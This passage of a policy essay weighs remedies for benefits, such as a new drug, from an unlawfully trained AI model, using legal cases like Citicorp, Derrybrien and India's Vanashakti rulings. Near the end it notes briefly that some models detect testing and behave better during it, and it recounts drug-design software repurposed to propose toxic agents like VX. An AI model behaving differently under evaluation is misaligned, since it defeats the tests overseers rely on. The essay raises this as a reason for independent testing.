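Marshall also gave reasons that still apply after the manufacturer has collapsed. The clothes would still have competed with clothes made by properly paid workers. Lenders like Citicorp often monitor their borrowers closely and may be able to insist that they obey the law. Marshall also rejected an argument that Ely hadn't broken the law because it was insolvent. He warned that such a rule would encourage failing companies to take on labour they probably couldn't pay for, which is a general deterrence argument about companies that may not be around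 to face a penalty.

Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, thought that Congress was concerned with businesses that were still operating and could keep undercutting their competitors, not with the distress sales that follow when a business fails. He was right that Ely could no longer undercut anyone, but Marshall's point about lenders is a good answer. If a lender to an AI laboratory knows that it could never sell an unlawfully trained model, it has a reason to inspect the training records before the laboratory fails.

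The ban on the clothes was much less drastic than a ban on the drug would be. Citicorp could cure the violation by paying the workers. During the appeal, courts also let it sell the clothes if it set aside money for the wages, eventually $1.5 million. No payment can make an oversized training run lawful, so a similar ban on the drug might never end.

Under a doctrine called abatement, American federal courts and many state courts cancel a conviction and end the prosecution if the defendant dies while appealing. A jury convicted Kenneth Lay, the founder of the energy company Enron, of fraud in May 2006. He died in July, and a judge threw out the conviction in October. Massachusetts's highest court abandoned the doctrine in 2019, when it restored the murder conviction of Aaron Hernandez, an American football player who had killed himself in prison during his appeal. The court added a note that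 he had died before the appeal was decided.

Abatement offers less support for accepting the drug than it first seems to. Courts usually drop a criminal case when the defendant dies during an appeal, even though punishing the dead could deter other people. But they do so partly because the defendant never got to finish the appeal, and the doctrine concerns his guilt and punishment. It doesn't give a dead thief's children a right to the paintings he stole. After Lay's death, the government could still pursue his money through civil claims.

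Courts are less willing to drop a case when a company dissolves than when a person dies, because companies could otherwise escape prosecution by choosing to dissolve. In *Melrose Distillers v. United States* (1959), the Supreme Court let a criminal case continue against companies that had dissolved after their indictment.

So a prosecution usually ends when the defendant dies, while the FTC's order and the ban in *Citicorp* still apply to the data and the goods, whoever holds them. By analogy, if the laboratory closed, fining it would be pointless, but its closure wouldn't make its model or its drug lawful to use. But neither case is evidence that refusal deters anyone. The FTC wanted to stop people from misusing the data again, and Marshall relied heavily on the wording of the statute and on fairness to competitors.

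### How could institutions make the commitment credible?

Kydland and Prescott recommend rules that are simple enough for everyone to notice when a policymaker departs from them, and slow to change except in emergencies. For example, they suggest that Congress could pass economic policy rules that take effect only after two years. A legislature could similarly ban hospitals from using drugs developed with unlawful AI, and delay any repeal by two years so that ministers couldn't lift the ban the week after patients protested.

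The delay makes the commitment credible by making it painful to escape. If the drug would save 5,000 people a year, a two-year delay would lead to 10,000 preventable deaths. An exception for emergencies would prevent those deaths, but patients' groups would reasonably call the situation an emergency, and developers would expect them to.

A rule doesn't have to be absolute. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* contrasts a simple rule, "no flood relief, period", with plans that set different responses to different circumstances in advance. A rule of refusal could exempt patients who would die without the drug, and hospitals could use the exemption without breaking any promise. But a developer could try to qualify for the exemption, so the legislature would have to decide beforehand how much deterrence to give up.

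Kavka notes that a defender can also make a threat more credible by handing control to a machine that retaliates automatically, or to people who are known to want to punish the offence. The competitors who obeyed the computation limit would be good candidates. If the law let them sue anyone who bought a tainted product, a government couldn't quietly stop enforcing the ban for diplomatic reasons, as Washington did when it held back its listing of DeepSeek. But competitors would also have a reason to bring weak cases, so courts would have to be able to dismiss those quickly.

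The nearest thing to Kavka's machine would be a system that erased a model's weights as soon as inspectors confirmed a breach, so that nobody could relent afterward. But erasure based on a mistaken finding would be just as irreversible, and the method wouldn't work for the drug, because its structure would remain in scientists' notes and published papers.

Institutions could also build a reputation by refusing consistently. Lewis mentions that staking one's reputation on a threat can create a real reason to carry it out. This works best if breaches are common enough for developers to see a pattern. If they are rare, an institution might get only one or two chances to refuse in a decade. And refusing a slightly better painkiller wouldn't show that a medicines agency would refuse a cure for a fatal disease.

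Nuclear powers may need less credibility than hospitals do. Lewis thought the Soviet Union would be deterred even if the United States intended to retaliate only when retaliation would do some good, because any nuclear counterattack would be terrible and nobody could be sure how far it would go. Refusal is a much smaller threat. A developer that sees a 50% chance of refusal may halve its sales forecast and still decide that the breach is worthwhile.

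### Could one AI leave nobody to deter?

A sufficiently powerful AI might make further violations impossible. Suppose a laboratory unlawfully builds a "transformative AI", a system that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A regulator then takes custody of it and uses it to watch every large group of AI chips in the world. If nobody can secretly exceed the limit again, refusing the system's other benefits would not prevent any violations, so deterrence gives no reason to refuse even a small benefit. There might still be overwhelming safety reasons not to run the system at all.

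A laboratory that expects to produce a slightly better painkiller has to worry about refusal, but one that expects to cure most diseases can assume that institutions will give in. Threatening to refuse such cures is much like one of Gauthier's apocalyptic threats, because carrying it out would do too much harm. The threat of refusal is therefore least credible against the most ambitious developers. Governments would have to stop them before they finished by other means, such as inspecting data centres or prosecuting the people in charge.

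A laboratory that kept control of the system wouldn't be gone in any sense. It might also be so powerful that it no longer needed anyone's acceptance, like the winner in Tan's model of an AI race.

Officials should be suspicious of any claim that there will be no more violators, since anyone who wants the benefits has a reason to make it. Lewis argued that an American president could never know, in the middle of a nuclear war, that retaliation had become pointless. A regulator would have similar trouble knowing that deterrence was no longer needed, because some country might have hidden chips, someone might have copied the weights, or a cheaper training method might let small groups build what the limit was meant to prevent.

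But doubt about whether other potential violators remain isn't enough to justify refusal. Suppose there may be ten, and that if they exist, refusing would lower each one's chance of a breach by 5 percentage points and so prevent 100 units of harm. If the benefit is worth 50 units, refusal makes sense only if officials think it more than 50% likely that those violators exist. If the benefit is worth 1,000 units, refusal doesn't make sense even if officials are certain they exist.

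That last result assumes that a breach still does only 200 units of harm. An AI that could cure most diseases could probably also do enormous damage, as could the next one built unlawfully. If each breach did 20,000 units of harm, the same 5-point fall would prevent 10,000 units, and refusing a benefit of 1,000 would pass the test if officials saw more than a 10% chance that the violators remained.

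## Can the benefit be kept without rewarding the violator?

Refusing a cure is a poor threat, partly because patients lose more than the violator does. Other remedies take something from the violator and still let patients have the drug. The table compares six of them, assuming the laboratory in the drug case still exists. If it has dissolved, any losses fall on its creditors and investors.

| Remedy | What the laboratory loses | What the public keeps | Who could impose it |
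|---|---|---|---|
| Confiscation for public use | The model and any future income from it | The drug, and others the model may design | A court, under a forfeiture law |
| Stripping profits | Its earnings from the drug | The drug, at the usual price | A court or regulator |
| Compulsory licensing, with payment to victims | Control of the patent, and the royalties | The drug, probably at a lower price | A patent office, court or government |
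| Delayed release | Its early sales | The drug, but later | A court |
| Approval after the fact, with a penalty | The penalty | Whatever the regulator approves | The regulator that enforces the limit |
| Emergency exception to refusal | All sales except those to patients who qualify | The drug, for patients with no alternative | A legislature beforehand, then a medicines agency |

A government could combine several of these, for instance by confiscating the weights and licensing the drug.

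### Confiscating the model

During the First World War, the US government seized thousands of German-owned patents and had many licensed to American companies. One covered Salvarsan, the main drug for syphilis, which the war had made scarce. A government could take over an unlawfully developed model in a similar way and have a public agency run it.

Governments normally have to pay for private property they take for public use, so taking the model would mean buying it from the violator. Forfeiture requires no payment because it takes property used in an offence or gained from one. In *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996), the US Supreme Court let a state keep a car without compensating the offender's wife, who owned half of it and knew nothing about the offence. Congress has since protected innocent owners in most federal civil forfeitures, so it would have to decide whether a laboratory's investors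 deserve the same protection.

Confiscation can deter some violators better than refusal can, because it stops them from using the model themselves. In the earlier example, a breach was worth $75 million to the trading firm even if everyone refused. If confiscation took away 80% of the firm's gain, the breach would be worth 100 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) − 10 = $50 million, and the firm would do better to take the lawful route, worth $60 million.

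It hardly deters the medical charity, which broke the limit so that patients could have the drug. They still get it, so a breach is worth $90 million to the charity, compared with $40 million if hospitals were certain to refuse. A public agency with more computers and chemists might even find more drugs with the model than the charity could have, and the charity would then probably have given up the model willingly.

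If institutions confiscated models from profit-seekers and refused the drugs only of violators who meant well, they would punish those with better motives more harshly, and charities would have a reason to disguise themselves as companies. It makes more sense to threaten something else that the charity's leaders value, such as their freedom or their right to run a laboratory. With the earlier figures, this penalty would have to be as bad for them as losing more than $60 million on top of the fine. A prison sentence might be bad enough, if the threat is believable.

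Confiscation also gives the government a reason to want breaches. An agency that wants a more powerful model than the law allows could wait for a laboratory to train one and then seize it, much as federal prosecutors once benefited from illegal searches by state police. If a treaty set the limit, other countries might suspect the government of arranging the breach. The government could reassure them by handing the weights to an international body, or by locking the weights away and keeping only the drug.

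### Taking the money or the patent

If a court takes the laboratory's profits, the drug stays on the market. If the court took the whole $100 million gain whenever anyone discovered a breach, breaking the limit would be worth only $40 million to a profit-seeker. But patients would still pay the same monopoly price, and part of it would now go to the state.

Under a compulsory licence, a government lets other companies make a patented product without the owner's consent, in return for a royalty. In 2012 India's patent office let the manufacturer Natco copy Bayer's cancer drug sorafenib. The price of a month's treatment fell from about 280,000 rupees to 8,800, and Natco had to pay Bayer a 6% royalty on its sales, later raised to 7%. Bayer hadn't broken any limit, and the office acted largely because few patients could afford the drug.

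The royalty should go to someone other than the laboratory. The World Trade Organization's patent rules normally entitle a patent's owner to payment, so a court would probably have to take the patent away first. If sales were $500 million a year, a 6% royalty would then raise $30 million a year. Refusing to enforce the patent would make the drug slightly cheaper but raise no money for victims.

If the laboratory had trained its model on stolen medical records, the money could go to the patients whose records it stole. If it had instead exceeded a limit on the size of training runs, part of the money might go to competitors who obeyed the limit. The rest could pay for more inspections, which would make the next breach easier to discover.

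A head-start injunction makes both the violator and patients wait. A court could avoid this by banning only the laboratory's own sales and licensing other manufacturers immediately. The laboratory would lose its early lead, and patients would wait only until another manufacturer could make the drug.

None of these financial remedies would worry the charity much.

### The wind farm at Derrybrien

Planning authorities often have to decide whether to approve something a developer has already built. One of the longest disputes was over a 70-turbine wind farm at Derrybrien, in the west of Ireland. A landslide during construction in October 2003 displaced half a million cubic metres of peat, according to Galway Bay FM's *An Bord Pleanála refuses substitute consent for Derrybrien windfarm*.

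In *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (2008), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Ireland broke EU law by giving "retention permission" for finished work the same effect as permission granted beforehand, without requiring developers to prove exceptional circumstances. The judges also held that Ireland had let a wind farm go ahead without a proper environmental assessment. They accepted that countries may regularise unlawful projects in some cases, but said that this must "remain the exception" and must not help anyone get around the rules. Their main worry was that developers who can expect approval later may not check beforehand whether their project needs an assessment.

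Ireland then created a new procedure for late approval, but the wind farm's operator didn't use it and the authorities didn't start it themselves. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-261/18 Commission v Ireland* (2019) fined Ireland €5 million plus €15,000 for every further day of delay, even though the original permits had become final under Irish law. The late assessment had to cover the damage done since the wind farm was completed and could lead the authorities to withdraw the permits.

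In February 2022 Ireland's planning board refused to approve the wind farm. The Irish Times' *ESB to decommission Derrybrien wind farm’s 70 turbines* reports that the board's own inspector had recommended approval. The board called the damage "clear, profound and unacceptable", according to Galway Bay FM's *ESB to decommission Derrybrien wind farm*. The Electricity Supply Board (ESB), the mostly state-owned company behind the project, decided to dismantle all the turbines.

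So an institution gave up clean electricity because of how the developer had produced it and the damage done. But this was probably a weak deterrent. The turbines had been running since 2006, so their owner had already benefited from most of their working life. The government, not the operator, paid the fines, which had reached €15.98 million by December 2022, according to Oireachtas (2022), the record of the Irish parliament. A final payment of €1.245 million, reported in Irish Legal News' *Ireland no longer being fined €15,000 per day over wind farm*, brought the total to about €17.2 million.

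Even the removal has involved another request for approval after the fact. In July 2025, the owner asked to leave the structures at and below ground level in place, according to Coimisiún Pleanála's *Case reference* (2025).

### India's three rulings

Since 2006, Indian developers have needed environmental clearance before they start many kinds of project. In 2017 the government gave those who had started without it six months to apply late. In 2021 it issued a memorandum that allowed late applications with no deadline. Two judges of India's Supreme Court struck down both measures in May 2025, in *Vanashakti v Union of India*. They called clearance after the fact "alien to environmental jurisprudence", as Supreme Court Observer's *Vanashakti III* recounts.

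In November 2025 a bench of three judges recalled that ruling by two votes to one, at the request of an association of property developers. SCC Online's *Ex-Post Environmental Clearances* sets out the reasoning on both sides. Chief Justice B. R. Gavai was mainly concerned about waste. Public projects worth 200 billion rupees, roughly $2 billion, might have to be demolished, including a 962-bed hospital in the state of Odisha and plants that treat industrial waste water. *Post Facto Environmental Clearance* (Pabreja and Kurian, 2026) also lists a cancer research institute. Because the law allowed such projects, the owners could then have applied for clearance and rebuilt them. Justice K. Vinod Chandran compared demolishing and rebuilding to "setting the clock back to save time".

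Justice Ujjal Bhuyan, one of the two judges who made the original ruling, dissented. He found the argument about pollution from demolition attractive at first sight but without merit. He wrote that making polluters pay can only repair damage, whereas requiring clearance first is meant to prevent it. He also objected to reopening the case for people who had shown "scant regard for the rule of law".

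Gavai's argument about waste is strong if one looks only at a finished hospital. But the argument gets stronger the more a developer builds before anyone intervenes, so a developer who expects judges to accept it has a reason to build fast. Bhuyan took this incentive more seriously, though he didn't have a very good answer for the patients who would have used the hospital.

A new three-judge bench decided the case in July 2026. It held that developers must ordinarily get clearance first, and that those who don't may face closure or demolition as well as a fine. According to SCC Online's *Can an Office Memorandum Create a Perpetual Ex Post Facto Environmental Clearance*, the judges said that a violator can't keep "the usufructs of his wrongdoing", meaning its fruits. They upheld the 2017 measure because it covered only projects already in breach on the day it appeared, so nobody could start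 a new project in the hope of using it. They struck down the 2021 memorandum as "a perpetual amnesty scheme", but let every existing clearance stand and told officials to finish processing pending applications.

An amnesty for past violators preserves deterrence only if potential violators believe it won't be repeated. The Indian government presented the 2017 window as a one-time measure, then opened another four years later. The court has left the government free to create more, as long as it uses the proper legal form and keeps them narrow. The Leaflet's *Vanashakti III Doesn't Close the Door on Ex-Post Facto Environmental Clearance* calls the ruling "a blueprint for the next round of regularisation". The situation closely resembles Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example, with a hospital in place of the houses.

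The relief was also generous. Supreme Court Observer's *Vanashakti III restores rule and exception* points out that the judges criticised the memorandum for treating violators much like law-abiding developers, but then gave similar treatment to everyone who had already applied.

### How large should the penalty be?

Approval after the fact can still deter if the penalty takes away what the developer gained by going first. Indian courts have set very different penalties. In a 2017 case, the Supreme Court made mining companies pay the full value of the minerals they had extracted without clearance. In 2020, it charged drug and chemical plants a flat 100 million rupees each (just over $1 million), regardless of what they had gained. With the earlier figures, taking the whole gain would deter the laboratory, but an extra $1 million fine would only reduce the value of a breach from $90 million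 to $89.5 million.

A penalty can also look larger than it is. RawLaw, an Indian legal news site, reports that the Supreme Court let a developer keep irregularly allotted land for about 3.18 billion rupees. The sum was the land's 2014 market value plus interest, roughly what an honest buyer would have paid. If violators who are caught pay only the lawful price, they end up no worse off than if they had followed the law.

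Quinn Glass built a large bottle factory without valid permission, and a competitor sued to stop the councils from approving it late. In a 2009 judgment published by The National Archives, an English judge set out a better test: planners could approve such a project in exceptional circumstances, provided that the developer gained no improper advantage by building first.

Fines are less useful when the violator is a public body. The Odisha hospital and the Irish wind farm both belonged to public organisations, so a fine would mostly have moved money from one public body to another. The Indian judges therefore said that future amnesties should include personal penalties for the officials responsible. Such penalties could also work for the medical charity, whose leaders also broke a rule for other people's benefit.

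Gavai's argument about waste covers only projects that the law could have allowed. Under Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty, a regulator could approve a training run of 10^23 FLOP, so a laboratory that did one without approval would be in much the same position as the Odisha hospital. The regulator could assess the model afterwards, approve it and take away the head start. But nobody could have approved a run of 10^26 FLOP, so if the regulator deleted the resulting model, no developer could lawfully rebuild it.

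The drug is different because no law ever prohibited the molecule itself. If hospitals refused it until a lawful laboratory had rediscovered it and repeated years of trials, they would end up with the same drug years later.

### Patients who are already waiting

A doctor would probably struggle to explain refusal to a patient the drug could have saved. If hospitals refuse the drug, patients whom their doctors know by name will die. The people whom refusal protects are unknown, and the breach that would harm them might never happen even if hospitals use the drug.

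Supporters of refusal can reply that future victims count equally, and that it would be arbitrary to value them less because nobody can identify them yet. Governments accept this when they fund flood defences with money that could have paid for operations.

Suppose refusing the drug would lead to 100 deaths but lower the chance of a later breach that would kill 10,000 people by 2 percentage points. Refusal would then save 200 lives on average, so someone who counts everyone equally should refuse. But if officials see only a 30% chance that refusal has this effect, and otherwise expect it to have none, the average falls to 60 lives and they should accept the drug. The studies of police searches give them little reason to be confident that refusal would work. The strongest argument for the patients is therefore that the benefit of refusing is uncertain, which holds even if people we can identify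 matter no more than others.

Refusal should also get credit only for the deterrence it adds to the other remedies. If prosecuting the executives and taking the profits would already lower the chance of a breach by 1.5 percentage points, refusal adds only the remaining half point, or 50 lives. In that case, hospitals should accept the drug even if the 2-point estimate is right.

Doctors also owe their own patients a loyalty that a legislature doesn't owe to any particular group. It would be unreasonable to expect each doctor to sacrifice her patients for deterrence. If anyone decides whether to make that sacrifice, it should be a legislature, before patients are waiting for treatment.

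A legislature that chose refusal could still make an emergency exception. One model is "expanded access" in American medicine, which lets some seriously ill patients take an unapproved drug if they have no satisfactory alternative. A company that charges for the drug can generally recover only its costs. If the legislature made a similar exception for the drugs it refused, dying patients would get treatment and the laboratory would make no profit.

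The law of evidence has an emergency exception too. In *New York v. Quarles* (1984), police caught a suspect in a supermarket and found his holster empty. An officer asked where the gun was before telling him about his right to remain silent, and the suspect pointed it out. The US Supreme Court admitted both the answer and the gun because a loaded weapon in a shop was a danger to the public. The exception covers only questions prompted by that kind of danger.

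An exception for drugs should likewise end when the need does, for example when another treatment becomes available. Someone other than the buyer should decide who qualifies, because exceptions tend to grow, as the Namibia exception did in northern Cyprus. But if the charity had aimed at a fatal disease from the start, even a narrow exception would give it what it wanted.

### Why testing has to come first

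These remedies settle who controls the model and who profits from it, but they don't make anything safer. At Derrybrien, years of litigation and millions of euros in fines did nothing to stabilise the hillside. According to Galway Bay FM, a report for the European Commission found in late 2021 that nobody had properly checked the landslide site since 2005. The report also criticised ESB's retrospective application.

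A regulator should therefore test the model before choosing a remedy for it. If an agency confiscates the weights and immediately uses them to look for more drugs, it takes the same risk the laboratory took, but on the public's behalf. If the model is too dangerous to run, there is no point in arguing about who should own it. Patients' needs may justify accepting more risk from the drug, but someone still has to estimate that risk. Even for expanded access, the FDA must find that the possible benefit justifies the risk.

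The laboratory's own safety records can't replace these tests. It hid the training run from inspectors, so it has shown that it will deceive a regulator when the stakes are high. It also has a financial reason to leave out bad results, and nobody independent observed its own tests.

Under a policy adopted in 1991, the FDA can stop reviewing a company's applications if it finds a pattern of false statements, until it has established which data are reliable. In 2009 it did this for drugs from a factory owned by the Indian manufacturer Ranbaxy, which it accused of falsifying test results. But it advised patients to keep taking their Ranbaxy medicines, because it had no evidence that the drugs already on sale were harmful.

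The same should apply to the laboratory's drug. If the laboratory ran the clinical trials itself, the medicines agency should compare the trial reports with the records of the hospitals that treated the volunteers, and have someone outside the laboratory analyse samples of the drug. It should demand a new trial only if these checks fail, because another trial could take years.

Outside experts should design their own tests of the weights and run them on computers with no internet connection. The laboratory's records can still help them decide what to test. Its records of dangerous behaviour are more believable than its records of safe behaviour, because it had little reason to invent evidence of danger. Passing the tests wouldn't prove that the model is safe, because some models can detect when they are being tested and may behave better.

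The tests also have to cover what people could do with the model. In 2022 researchers at a small American drug company reported that they had changed their drug-design software to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX. A model that can find new medicines may also be able to design poisons, so the agency that keeps it will need to guard it even if the model never misbehaves on its own.
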